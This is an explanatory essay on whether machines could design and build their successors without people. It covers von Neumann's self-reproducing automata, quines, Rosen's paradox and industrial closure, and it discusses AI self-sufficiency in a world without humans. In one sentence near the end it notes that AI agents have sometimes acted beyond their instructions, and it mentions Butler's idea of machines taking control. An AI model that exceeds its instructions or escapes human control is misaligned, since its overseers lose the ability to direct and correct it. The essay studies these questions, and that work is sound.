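# Could machines design and build their own successors without people?

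## The argument, and what a machine would have to supply for itself

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Philosophers were already arguing about whether this was possible in the late 1600s. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of self-replication based on an abstract machine that can construct any machine, including itself, from a description. Nobody has yet built a full-scale physical self-replicating machine. But computers now help design the chips inside computers, and robots help assemble the finished machines, so it has become a practical question whether machines could design and build their own successors without people.

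The work consists of self-design and self-assembly. Self-design means that a machine, or a population of machines, works out the design of its own successor. Self-assembly here means that machines make and put together other machines of their kind (chemists use the word for parts that join up by themselves).

### The argument in premises

One argument for answering "no" runs like this:

1. Computers take part in designing and building computers.
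2. They do so only when people start the work and supply the materials and the energy.
3. So machines do not design and build themselves, and perhaps they never could.

Machines already do much of the work of making other machines. In *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, a history of the idea of self-replicating machines, Taylor and Dorin (2020) note that other machines probably made every component of a phone, bicycle or toaster, mined and processed the raw materials, and carried the finished product from factory to shop. Machines have taken on design work more recently. The book's closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*, found self-designing machines in early science fiction but no serious scientific investigation of them.

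That was in 2020. In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that went from design to production in nine months with help from OpenAI's models. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published that November, adds that the models optimized circuits in the chip, so software had improved the kind of hardware it runs on. Robots are also helping with assembly. The chip designer Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer Hon Hai say robots have raised the success rate of critical steps in assembling the GB300 NVL72, a rack-sized AI computer, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026).

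People's contribution is just as visible. In August 2026 a startup, Architect Labs, announced that its AI system had designed and verified an AI chip, Redwood, in under two weeks. Two human architects had written the specification. The design was then running on an FPGA, a stock chip that engineers can reconfigure to behave like a new circuit, so the AI had supplied the design and an ordinary factory had supplied the hardware. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) describes a similar division of labor. Agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, came up with a new processor architecture, but people decided what the processor should be good at by choosing 25 test programs and letting the agents tune their designs on ten of them.

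As a description of 2026, then, the argument holds.

### From "do not" to "could not"

The fact that machines depend on people now doesn't show that they always will, just as a baby's dependence on its parents for food doesn't show that it will always need them to feed it. To show that machines' dependence is permanent, the argument needs a further premise that people now supply at least one thing that no machine or collection of machines could ever supply.

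A defender of that premise needs only one such item. An opponent has to show that machines could cover the whole list at once, which is much harder. The premise also comes in several strengths. The strongest version is that a self-copying machine involves a logical contradiction. A weaker version is that the machine is logically consistent but breaks some law of physics. The weakest is that it is possible but too expensive and fiddly for anyone ever to finish.

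Nobody has demonstrated the stronger versions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, report no logical or fundamental obstacle to a machine system that makes all of its own parts. Taylor and Dorin judge the remaining barriers to be mainly technical and economic. But finding no fundamental obstacle doesn't show that such a system can work, and *The Next Evolution* still calls a physical machine that gathers all its own materials "a distant dream".

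The practical version of the argument is more plausible. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee puts the chance that AI never learns to do without people at 10 or 20%. His reason is that the human body may rely on a kind of technology that has no equivalent in steel and plastic. A cut finger, for example, heals. He notes that aircraft outperform birds in some ways, but no engineer is close to building an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch. Still, Lee thinks that enough capable AI would probably find a way around the problem, though it might take decades. His doubt is about how hard the engineering is, not about whether machines could in principle supply what people do.

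### Needing energy and needing people

The phrase "supply the materials and the energy" combines two separate claims, that machines need matter and energy and that they need people to bring them.

Machines would need matter and energy to reproduce, just as living things do. An oak, for example, needs sunlight, water and minerals. Freitas and Merkle respond to the objection that a system with no exchange with its surroundings could not copy itself without violating the laws of thermodynamics. They say that a fully self-replicating system would still take in materials and energy, but from nearby, and that it could manage the flow itself without human help.

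Taylor and Dorin go further and deny that anything reproduces alone. They write that in every case a suitable structure and a suitable environment together produce the copy. In earlier work that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites, Taylor classes even DNA's copying as "assisted", because the molecule depends on enzymes to unwind the double helix and join the bases of the new strand.

Self-reproducing structures can vary greatly in how much they do themselves and how much they leave to their surroundings. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made simple blocks that could link up into copies of a starting pattern if there were plenty of loose blocks around. The blocks could be simple because the environment did so much. Von Neumann's design specified and controlled far more of the process itself, and it had hundreds of thousands of parts. According to *The Next Evolution*, the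 extra complexity widens the range of places in which a machine might reproduce.

On this view, people are part of the environment in which computers multiply, much as enzymes are part of the environment in which DNA multiplies (the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler pictured machines as parasites on unwitting human help). The premise about people then means that computers at present multiply only where there are people. Whether they could also multiply where there is sunlight, air, water and rock but no people depends on how much of the work machines can take over from their surroundings.

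### Three kinds of closure

Engineers call a system "closed" in some respect when it can meet its own needs in that respect. For Freitas and Merkle, the question is whether what the system can produce equals or exceeds what it consists of and consumes. *The Next Evolution* distinguishes three kinds of closure.

*Production closure* means that a machine can make all of its own components. A lathe, which shapes metal by spinning it against a cutting tool, can cut the screws and spindles of another lathe, but it cannot make the electric motor, so a lathe alone does not have production closure.

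*Material closure* means that the machine can collect from its surroundings all the raw materials for its offspring. A bread machine can turn flour, water and yeast into a loaf, but it cannot collect those ingredients itself.

*Energy closure* means that the machine can obtain all the energy it uses, both to run and to reproduce. A chainsaw can cut enough firewood to heat a house all winter, but it lacks energy closure because it runs on gasoline from a refinery. An industry needs energy to build new generators as well as to run everything else.

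Filling one gap tends to open others. If the lathe is given a motor, the system also needs a machine to draw copper wire and another to wind it into coils. Those machines need dies, bearings and motors of their own. In 1980, a NASA study group working on a self-copying lunar factory proposed that designers compare what the factory needs with what it can make, add machines to fill the gaps, and repeat the comparison with the new machines included. On each pass, they check whether the factory can make every part, in sufficient numbers and fast enough.

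Most designs do not cover the full list. Freitas and Merkle cite preliminary studies of manufacturing in space that concluded that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. Engineers sometimes call the missing 4 to 10% "vitamin parts", by analogy with vitamin C, which people have to eat because their bodies cannot make it. People are still considered able to reproduce despite this dependence.

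Microchips top everyone's list of vitamin parts. Producing a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, so the planner of a lunar factory would rather ship the chips than the chip plant. That is sensible for a factory that makes solar cells, but it is awkward for the question of whether computers could build computers, because the computer is the part designers are quickest to leave out of what the factory makes for itself.

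Freitas and Merkle also list *information closure*, which means that the system can command and control every step of its own construction. They regard computer viruses, which spread with nobody directing them, as proof that artificial things can achieve it. The proof is narrow, since a virus copies itself on computers that people built and plugged in, but it does show that the instructions for each new copy need not come from a person.

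### One machine or a whole industry

A single machine such as a laptop won't build a copy of itself, but reproduction can also be collective. Taylor and Dorin ask whether a large number of different machines could together build a copy of every machine in the group. *The Next Evolution* describes a hypothetical factory of thousands or millions of machines that reaches production and material closure as a whole, even if no machine in it does so alone. A lathe in this factory doesn't need to be able to make motors if a coil winder can.

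Real industry has come close to this for some products. Ford's River Rouge complex outside Detroit, which the company began building in 1918, took in ore, lumber and limestone from Ford's own mines, mills and quarries in Michigan, and coal from its fields in West Virginia and Kentucky. The plant made its own iron, steel, glass, tires and engines. Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly 100% closure in making cars. But it produced only cars, tractors and some naval vessels, and did not build a copy of itself.

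Freitas and Merkle borrow an example of a system that does make more of itself from an earlier writer, Friedman: the set of all factories in the United States. Together those factories must be able to produce more factories, since otherwise the existing ones could not have been built. Critics have objected that this economy includes people and would soon stop if they did not have children. Freitas and Merkle reply that if medicine abolished aging, a workforce that never reproduced could run the factories forever. They also argue that a system that produces all of its own structure deserves the name "self-replicating" whether people steer it by remote control or it steers itself.

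Neither reply helps with the argument about computers, because ageless workers are still workers, and a remote-controlled factory still needs someone to operate it, whatever we call the factory. The American example is useful for a different reason. It suggests that machines and people together already form a system that can make more of all its own equipment. The remaining question is whether machines could also do the people's share of the work.

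### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, turned this into a test for a "self-sufficient" AI population in a January 2026 post for the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*. The population includes the AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain the industry. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely, or at least until they reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died.

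According to the post, AIs would have to operate robots that repair the power system and data centers just to stay switched on. To multiply, they could first shrink their models or make their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centers and power sources. Over a longer period, they would need substitutes for whatever grew scarce and protection against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can knock out power grids. Cotra wrote that AI systems at the time clearly lacked the capabilities for all this.

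Cotra's definition requires machines to be already in place and doing the work, as well as able to do it. Suppose AI systems could build and maintain power plants by operating robots, but people still did the job. If those people all died, the AIs might not get enough robots working before the grid failed, though Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution. An earlier proposal by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, requires only the ability. As Coinlive reported it, Buterin would call an AI "general" if it could carry on civilization by itself from inside a robot body after all humans had disappeared.

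Cotra counts the difference as an advantage because she predicts that once AI can handle every part of its own production, AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers will race to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and she thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Anyone who expects slower adoption will put self-sufficiency later, even if they agree with her about what AI will be able to do.

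The test also allows for degrees. Cotra and Lee discuss weaker milestones, which depend on how many people a given population of AIs still needs and how much those people have to know. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees, but nobody has made the detailed map of the industry that Cotra would like to see. Lee suspects that the last tasks will be hard to automate because they are so scattered. If a robot at a mine in Chile can't do 1% of the job, somebody has to be in Chile to do it. Cotra expects a period in which a few humans still do odd tasks and no one can tell whether the system could manage without them.

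People currently work at every step of building a new machine, so finding out where they are still necessary means examining each step. Something has to start the work, such as a command, a goal or a budget, and something has to design the new machine. Factories have to make the chips, and robots have to assemble the machine and more robots. Mines and refineries have to provide the materials. Power plants have to provide the energy, including the energy to build more power plants.

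## How a machine can contain the instructions for building itself

People who argue that a self-copying machine involves a logical contradiction usually start from a puzzle about its instructions. Suppose a machine builds things by following a description it carries inside it. To copy itself, it needs a complete description of itself. But that description is part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

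A machine laid out on a grid of cells is also too small to hold a full list of its own cells. John von Neumann worked this out in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which the logician Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death. To describe a rectangle of *n* cells, the machine needs a number for the state of each cell, a comma after each number and a few extra figures for size and position. That takes at least 2*n* + 12 cells, but a machine of *n* cells has only *n*.

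Living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution they have become more complicated. Von Neumann noticed that machines, by contrast, seem able to build only machines simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as equipment for acting on the description. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he explained how a machine could match living things.

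### One tape, used twice

Von Neumann took his starting point from Alan Turing, who had shown in 1936 that a single computing machine can imitate any other if it has a description of the other machine on a tape. Von Neumann wanted a machine that would build the thing described instead of imitating it. His design has three working parts and a tape:

- The *constructor* reads a description of any machine and builds that machine out of parts lying around.
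- The *copier* duplicates any tape.
- The *controller* switches the other two on and off in the right order.
- The *tape* carries a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not describe itself.

In the version that Burks spells out, the machine reproduces as follows:

1. The controller starts the copier, which makes two more copies of the tape without acting on the instructions. There are now three tapes.
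2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the instructions on one tape and uses that tape up as it goes. The result is a new constructor, copier and controller, with no tape.
3. The controller attaches a second tape to the new machine and cuts the machine loose. The third tape stays with the parent.

Parent and offspring now have the same equipment and the same tape, so either can begin again.

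The regress stops because the machine uses the tape in two ways. The constructor follows the instructions on the tape, and the copier duplicates the tape's marks without interpreting them. The copier can do this for a tape of any length, so the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. Similarly, an office photocopier can copy its own repair manual even if the manual doesn't explain how to make manuals.

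Von Neumann argued that this isn't circular, even though the tape describes the controller that handles it. An engineer can first design all three working parts to handle any tape, and then write the tape that describes them. Adding this tape doesn't change the design.

Von Neumann also considered doing without the tape and letting the machine inspect itself. But the machine would have to prod a working part to find out its state, which may set the part off and change others. A tape doesn't change when the machine reads it. He thought it "very likely" that direct self-inspection would also run into logical paradoxes, but he did not prove this. Researchers have since explored self-inspecting designs on a small scale, and *The Next Evolution* reports doubts about their reliability.

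Living cells use DNA in the same two ways. One set of enzymes copies the sequence regardless of what it codes for, and other machinery reads it to make proteins. Von Neumann compared his tape to a gene five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger wrote in 1944 that chromosomes were both the architect's plan and the builder. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner, who later called this a mistake because the code only describes the machinery that carries it out. A tape cannot build anything on its own, so the first constructor has to come from somewhere else.

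### A program that prints its own text

The same trick works in software. This two-line program, in the language Python, prints exactly its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name *s*. The template has a blank, written `%r`, where its own text belongs. The second line fills the blank with the stored text and prints the result.

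So the program uses *s* twice, as the template and as the text inserted into it. In the template, Python replaces `%r` with the inserted text, starts a new line at `\n`, and turns `%%` into a single `%`. In the inserted text, Python leaves these symbols unchanged and puts quotation marks around the whole string. The template doesn't have to contain a copy of itself, just as von Neumann's tape doesn't have to describe the tape.

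Programmers call a program that prints its own full text a *quine*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 implies that every general-purpose programming language has quines. It also implies that a program can reconstruct its own full text and use it in any further calculation, such as counting its own letters.

A quine reproduces only text, though. Python and the computer do the reading and copying, and the program prints neither of them.

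### Two model machines

Von Neumann sketched a more physical version in June 1948, in talks to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The machine floats on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. Burks, who reconstructed the details from the listeners' notes and memories, named it the *kinematic* model because it deals with movement and contact but ignores force and energy.

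There were eight kinds of parts, four of which handled signals: one produced pulses, one passed on a pulse if it received one from either of two inputs, one if it received pulses from both, and one if it received a pulse only from the first. The other four were a rigid girder, a "fusing organ" that welded parts together, a "cutting organ" that separated them, and a "muscle" that shrank to nothing when stimulated.

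To join two girders, the machine would contract one muscle to pull them together and another to bring up the fusing organ. It would then fire the organ and relax the muscles. It would identify loose parts by sending a pulse into whatever bumped into it. A signal-carrying part would pass the pulse on, a girder would not, and a muscle would contract.

The tape was a chain of girders, with an extra girder sticking out at a joint for a 1 and a bare joint for a 0. The machine could therefore build tapes from the same parts as everything else. Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, criticizes Turing's machine as unphysical because its tape is distinct from the head that processes it. That objection is weaker against a machine whose tape and working parts come from the same supply of parts.

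The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested a setting that would be easier to analyze, which became the *cellular* model. It is an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. At each time step, a square's new state depends only on its own previous state and those of its four neighbors. A square is blank in one state, and in others it passes pulses in a particular direction or combines pulses from several directions.

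A machine in this world is a pattern of states. It builds by sending pulses along a path to blank squares. The pulses switch the squares, one after another, into the states specified on the tape. The new machine stays inactive during construction so that its finished parts don't interfere with the work. Once it is complete, the parent starts it with a single pulse.

Von Neumann began writing up this model in late 1952 and left it unfinished in 1953. Burks showed how to complete the design, but decades passed before anyone had a full working version. In 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published one that used 32 states instead of 29. Its body took up 6,329 squares and its tape 145,315, and it needed about 63 billion ticks to copy itself, which is two years at a thousand ticks a second. In 2008 William Buckley published self-copying machines that work with von Neumann's original 29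 states. Better software has since cut the running time for machines of this kind to minutes on a desktop computer.

This shows that a machine of von Neumann's type can copy itself without logical contradiction, because a pattern that follows fixed rules ends up next to a working copy of itself.

### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann also thought that below some minimum level of complexity, machines can make only machines simpler than themselves. Above it, they can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so, and the process can become "explosive". He guessed that the minimum was "in the millions" of parts if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds, but said he had no good estimate.

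If someone adds a description of another device, such as a lathe, to the machine's tape, the machine makes a lathe as well as a copy of itself. If a random error then changes the lathe's description, the machine's offspring make the altered lathe and pass the change on. But an error in the description of the constructor, copier or controller usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

This gives machines a way to become more complicated over the generations, but von Neumann did not show that they would. A constructor can build something more complicated than itself only if something has already put the extra complexity on the tape. He left evolution mostly for later work, partly because he had no precise definition of a more efficient machine. Most random changes also wreck the cellular machines that people have built since.

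Von Neumann never proved that machines below a certain level of complexity can only build machines simpler than themselves. He based the claim mainly on the observation that machine tools make things simpler than themselves, and in a 1948 lecture he said only that it was "probably" true. He had no definition of complexity beyond a rough count of parts, which depends on what someone chooses to call a part.

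Simple things such as growing crystals and Lionel Penrose's blocks also copy themselves. Von Neumann ruled out crystals by requiring that a self-reproducing thing be able to pass on mutations. According to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, he wanted self-reproduction mainly as a way to get machines complex enough to solve real problems. His threshold is best read as a conjecture about machines that can build many different things. We can't use it to determine whether a modern industry, with far more than a few million parts, is complex enough to run without people.

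### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann acknowledged that by assuming ready-made parts, he had thrown "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

In the kinematic model, girders and muscles drift past ready-made, and the model leaves out mining the metal and making the muscles. Von Neumann warned that the problem disappears if the parts are large enough. If the supply contained finished robot arms and computers, a robot that plugged one into the other would count as self-reproducing, although it had done almost none of the work. In the cellular model, blank squares turn into machinery when a signal arrives, so the machine gets its material from empty space.

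The proof also leaves out energy. Von Neumann planned to deal with it later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts. In the cellular model, squares follow their rules forever without fuel, and construction produces no scrap or heat. The surroundings also have to be empty. If a growing family of machines ran into another active pattern, von Neumann expected "unforeseeable malfunctions". So the proof covers the instructions and production from a given list of parts, but not how a machine would obtain the raw materials and energy.

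Nothing wears out either, whereas real parts fail, a problem von Neumann discussed separately. Suppose a computer makes one error in every 10 billion operations and has to carry out a trillion. It will make about 100 errors, which ruins the result. Now suppose three such computers do the same work, compare answers after every operation, and adopt the majority answer. The system goes wrong only if two of them err on the same operation. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of this is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per operation, or about one in 33 million for the whole job.

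That makes a system of unreliable parts far more reliable, but it requires three times the hardware and doesn't repair broken parts. When the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch asked about machines that could replace their own damaged parts, von Neumann said he saw no obstacle in principle. He attributed the difficulty to the materials, since injured tissue tends to restore itself and metal mostly doesn't.

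### Rosen's paradox

In 1959 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the idea of a self-reproducing machine "appears to contain an internal inconsistency". He treated a machine as a mathematical function, a rule that turns inputs into outputs. To define a function, mathematicians normally first say what its possible inputs and outputs are. If a machine's output is itself, the function is one of its own outputs, so it seems we would already need the function to define it.

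Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, traced the paradox to one optional assumption of set theory. In set theory a function *f* is a set of pairs, each made up of an input and an output. If *f* turns some input *a* into *f* itself, then the pair (*a*, *f*) is a member of *f*. The usual way to build that pair out of sets is {{*a*}, {*a*, *f*}}, which gives a loop:

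*f* ∈ {*a*, *f*} ∈ (*a*, *f*) ∈ *f*

where ∈ means "is a member of". A rule called the axiom of restriction forbids such loops. But the other standard axioms neither imply the rule nor conflict with it, so mathematicians can adopt it or drop it. Löfgren showed that without it, a function that produces itself need not lead to any contradiction.

In an earlier reply in 1966, Guttman had tried to avoid the paradox by letting the offspring differ slightly from the parent. Löfgren pointed out that this doesn't help if the offspring can do everything the parent does, because the same loop comes back.

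Löfgren distinguished this "complete" self-reproduction, in which a thing needs nothing explained or supplied from outside, from the ordinary kind, in which a machine such as von Neumann's relies on parts and rules that it didn't make. He saw no logical difficulty in the ordinary kind, and noted that its possibility follows easily from Kleene's theorem. A parent machine and its offspring are also two separate objects that match, so the parent doesn't have to produce itself.

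### Closure to efficient causation

Rosen's later argument, in his 1991 book *Life Itself*, uses two terms from Aristotle. When a baker turns flour into bread, the flour is the *material cause* of the bread and the baker is the *efficient cause*. In a living cell, many of the efficient causes are enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The cell makes its own enzymes, but something must also make whatever makes the enzymes, and so on, which could lead to another infinite regress.

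Rosen's way out was a loop of three equations:

- *B* = *f*(*A*). Metabolism, *f*, turns nutrients, *A*, into the cell's products, *B*.
- *f* = Φ(*B*). A repair process, Φ, uses those products to renew the metabolism.
- Φ = *B*(*f*). The products, now acting as a maker, renew the repair process.

The system itself makes every maker in the list. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation". *Closure causal* (2013) stresses that only the system's organization is closed, and that it still takes in matter and energy. According to *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010), it isn't controversial that organisms make their own catalysts, but it is controversial to infer from this, as Rosen did, that an organism is not a mechanism and that no computer can simulate one.

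Rosen argued, roughly, that if a computer can run a model of a system, the model splits into separate pieces. A component like *B*, which is both a product and a maker, becomes two pieces. Each piece then needs its own maker, and the regress returns. Rosen counted a process as simulable only if a computer could finish the calculation in a finite number of steps, and this calculation never finishes.

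Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered with a solution to Rosen's own equations. They used the lambda calculus, a notation for computation from the 1930s in which the same expression can be a function in one place and an input or output in another. If *fA* means "*f* applied to *A*", the equations become *fA* = *B*, Φ*B* = *f* and *Bf* = Φ. Substituting the first and third into the second gives

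*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

with *f* on both sides. Now let *G* be the operation that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). The equation asks for an *f* that *G* leaves unchanged, so that *Gf* = *f*. The lambda calculus has a standard expression, *Y*, that supplies one for any operation, because *G*(*YG*) = *YG*. So *f* = *YG* is a solution, and *B* and Φ follow from it. As software, this would be a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first.

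Such a loop may run forever. Mossio and colleagues reply that a calculation that doesn't stop is different from a problem that no program can compute. Many useful programs, such as those that control traffic lights, aren't supposed to stop. They grant that Rosen's proof might be formally correct if "computable" covers only calculations that always finish, but computer scientists don't use the word so narrowly. On this reading, the dispute is over whether a model has to halt.

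Rosen's defenders, including A. H. Louie, argue that computers can't handle the circular definitions, which they call "impredicative" because each defines a thing by reference to a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues deny that Rosen's equations are impredicative, and point out that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Chemero and Turvey, who had made this objection, conceded in 2008 that impredicative definitions do not necessarily make a system uncomputable. *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science* (Korbak, 2023) instead questions Rosen's assumption that a model of a living system can ignore how the system changes over time and what it is made of.

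Mossio and colleagues offer their solution as proof that one exists and don't claim that it resembles a real metabolism. They also accept Rosen's distinction between simulating a system and reproducing its causes. Three programs can write one another, but none of them makes the computer they run on. In a Turing machine the only efficient cause is the head that reads the tape, and nobody has built one that makes its own head. Mossio and colleagues agree that life is not computable in this sense.

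That is true of the computers people have built so far, but it doesn't rule out a factory that makes computers. Von Neumann's kinematic machine would assemble new control circuits along with everything else, if the parts were available. An industry could do the same collectively if this year's machines built next year's, including the machines that make chips. Earlier machines would then have built every machine except the first ones, which people built.

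## What it means for people to start the process

If machines one day built all other machines, people would still have built the first ones. In that sense people will always have started the process. But people also start it in more everyday ways, such as typing a request or paying for a factory. "Starting" can mean at least four things:

- *Building the first machine.* People make the equipment from which all later machines descend.
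- *Giving the command.* Someone tells a machine to begin work on its successor.
- *Choosing the goal.* Someone decides that there should be a successor and what it should be good at.
- *Granting money and permission.* Someone pays for the work, and someone allows it to go ahead.

People had to build the first machines only once. They still give commands, choose goals and approve budgets for each new generation of computers, so any permanent need for people is more likely to come from these tasks.

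### Building the first machine

No machine could have built the first machine, because the builder would then have been an earlier machine. This would still be true if machines had gone on copying themselves for a million years after the last person died, so it doesn't show that machines need people to build their successors. Likewise, bacteria can reproduce even though the first living cell didn't come from another cell.

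Engineers call the equipment that people supply at the start the *seed*. A self-copying system needs its seed only once, with two exceptions. If every factory stopped and rusted, someone outside the system would have to supply another. People would also have to keep supplying equipment if each new model required tools that the old machines couldn't make. For example, machines might be able to copy this year's chip, but each year's new chip might require a new kind of lens that only people can grind. People would then have to restart the process every year, even though the machines could copy themselves.

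### Giving the command

The command to start is the easiest part to hand over to a machine. An alarm clock can start a coffee machine, and in von Neumann's cellular model the parent machine starts its offspring with a single pulse.

A short command can also set off a great deal of work. Ada Lovelace explained how in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Punched cards would have controlled the engine, which could wind them back and use them again. In one of her examples, the engine had to eliminate the unknowns from a set of ten equations. This takes 330 repetitions of the same steps, two multiplications and a subtraction. By her count, three cards could replace 330, and the same three would work for a much larger set of equations.

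Lovelace's loop stops after a fixed number of rounds. A machine without such a limit continues until it breaks, runs out of materials or gets an order to stop. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Unsalable bottles might bankrupt the owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If every machine's program included an order to build another machine, people would need to give that order only once.

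### Whether a machine can originate anything

Lovelace also wrote the classic statement of the case for dependence. To guard against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers, she warned that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She meant that people had to know which operations to perform, not that they had to know the answers in advance. The engine could then work out results that nobody had ever had time to calculate, but in her view it couldn't come up with the procedure.

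Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that the Analytical Engine could originate anything. But the engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could have too, with a suitable program.

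Another version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked how anyone could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles. People have teachers too, so we can't rule out a machine's originality just because it was taught, though this doesn't show that machines are original.

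Turing rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. He said machines surprised him all the time, often because he had done his own calculations in a hurry. He expected critics to credit the surprise to his mind and not to the machine, but he thought their claim rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper, he describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study the answers and predict the next one. That is good evidence that a simple program can be unpredictable, but something can be unpredictable without being able to design anything, as a roulette wheel is.

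Turing compared minds to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, but that a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. But it does suggest that the source of the first idea matters less than whether each idea leads to more than one other. A person might supply the first idea for a self-improving machine and then contribute nothing more.

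Turing also sketched how a machine could arrive at orders of its own. Suppose it stores two facts, that everything the teacher says is true and that the teacher says "Do your homework now". It combines them into an order and starts the homework, because its makers built it to act on such orders. That order still comes from the teacher, but Turing thought the machine could produce others itself by generalizing from experience, such as an order not to use a method when another has proved faster.

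### Carrying out someone else's intentions

By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play checkers. The simplest game-playing programs judge a move by giving fixed weights to such things as the number of pieces lost and how freely the rest can move. Wiener explained that a learning program also reviews past games and changes the weights to fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly outplay the people who had programmed them, though they were still clumsy at finishing off an opponent.

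Wiener concluded that learning machines were no longer completely under their makers' control. He rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and complained that this belief had led people to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

Arthur Samuel defended the belief in a reply that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", in the excerpts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. The intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

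Wiener and Samuel could agree about everything the checkers program did. It found weights that its programmer hadn't chosen, which supports Wiener. It used them to try to win at checkers because its programmer had set it that task, which was Samuel's point. No amount of skill at checkers would settle their disagreement, because Samuel's point was about who decided that the program should try to win.

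The statistician I. J. Good was less patient with the slogan that a computer does only what its program tells it to, except when it goes wrong. Good (1962) recalled that people used to say this at computing conferences. He thought it had helped to explain computers to newcomers but had "begun to wear thin" now that computers could play checkers and prove elementary theorems. Samuel kept to his view. In comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) agreed that computers were rapidly closing the gap with the brain, but he still endorsed Wiener's own view from 1952 that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and not from "an independent will".

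Suppose Samuel was right, and someone tells a group of machines to keep building better versions of themselves, which they do for a hundred generations. Every decision they make, including the design of the hundredth generation, is then a subsidiary intention derived from that first instruction. Samuel could truthfully trace all of it back to a person, but that person might have died centuries earlier. His argument limits what we can say about whose intentions the machines are carrying out, but not how long they can keep doing so.

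AI agents already derive many intentions from the goals people give them. An agent typically breaks a request into steps, tries them, and changes its plan when one fails. At Architect Labs, for example, people chose the goal, and the software chose many of the steps over nearly two weeks of work. Agents have sometimes acted beyond their instructions, but going too far in pursuit of someone else's goal is different from choosing one.

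Two weeks is a long time for software to work from one specification, even if people stepped in along the way. But that work covered only the design. Nobody has yet given agents a single instruction and had them make new computers from start to finish.

### Goals of one's own

A deeper argument, that a machine can never have a goal that is really its own, goes back at least to Immanuel Kant, who compared living things with a watch in 1790. The wheels of a watch move one another but don't make one another. A watch doesn't replace its missing parts, repair itself or produce more watches, and it exists because a watchmaker made it. In a tree, by contrast, the parts produce and maintain one another. *The Next Evolution* traces the idea of organisms as self-organizing systems from Kant to the twentieth-century biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Rosen's loop of makers is a related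 idea.

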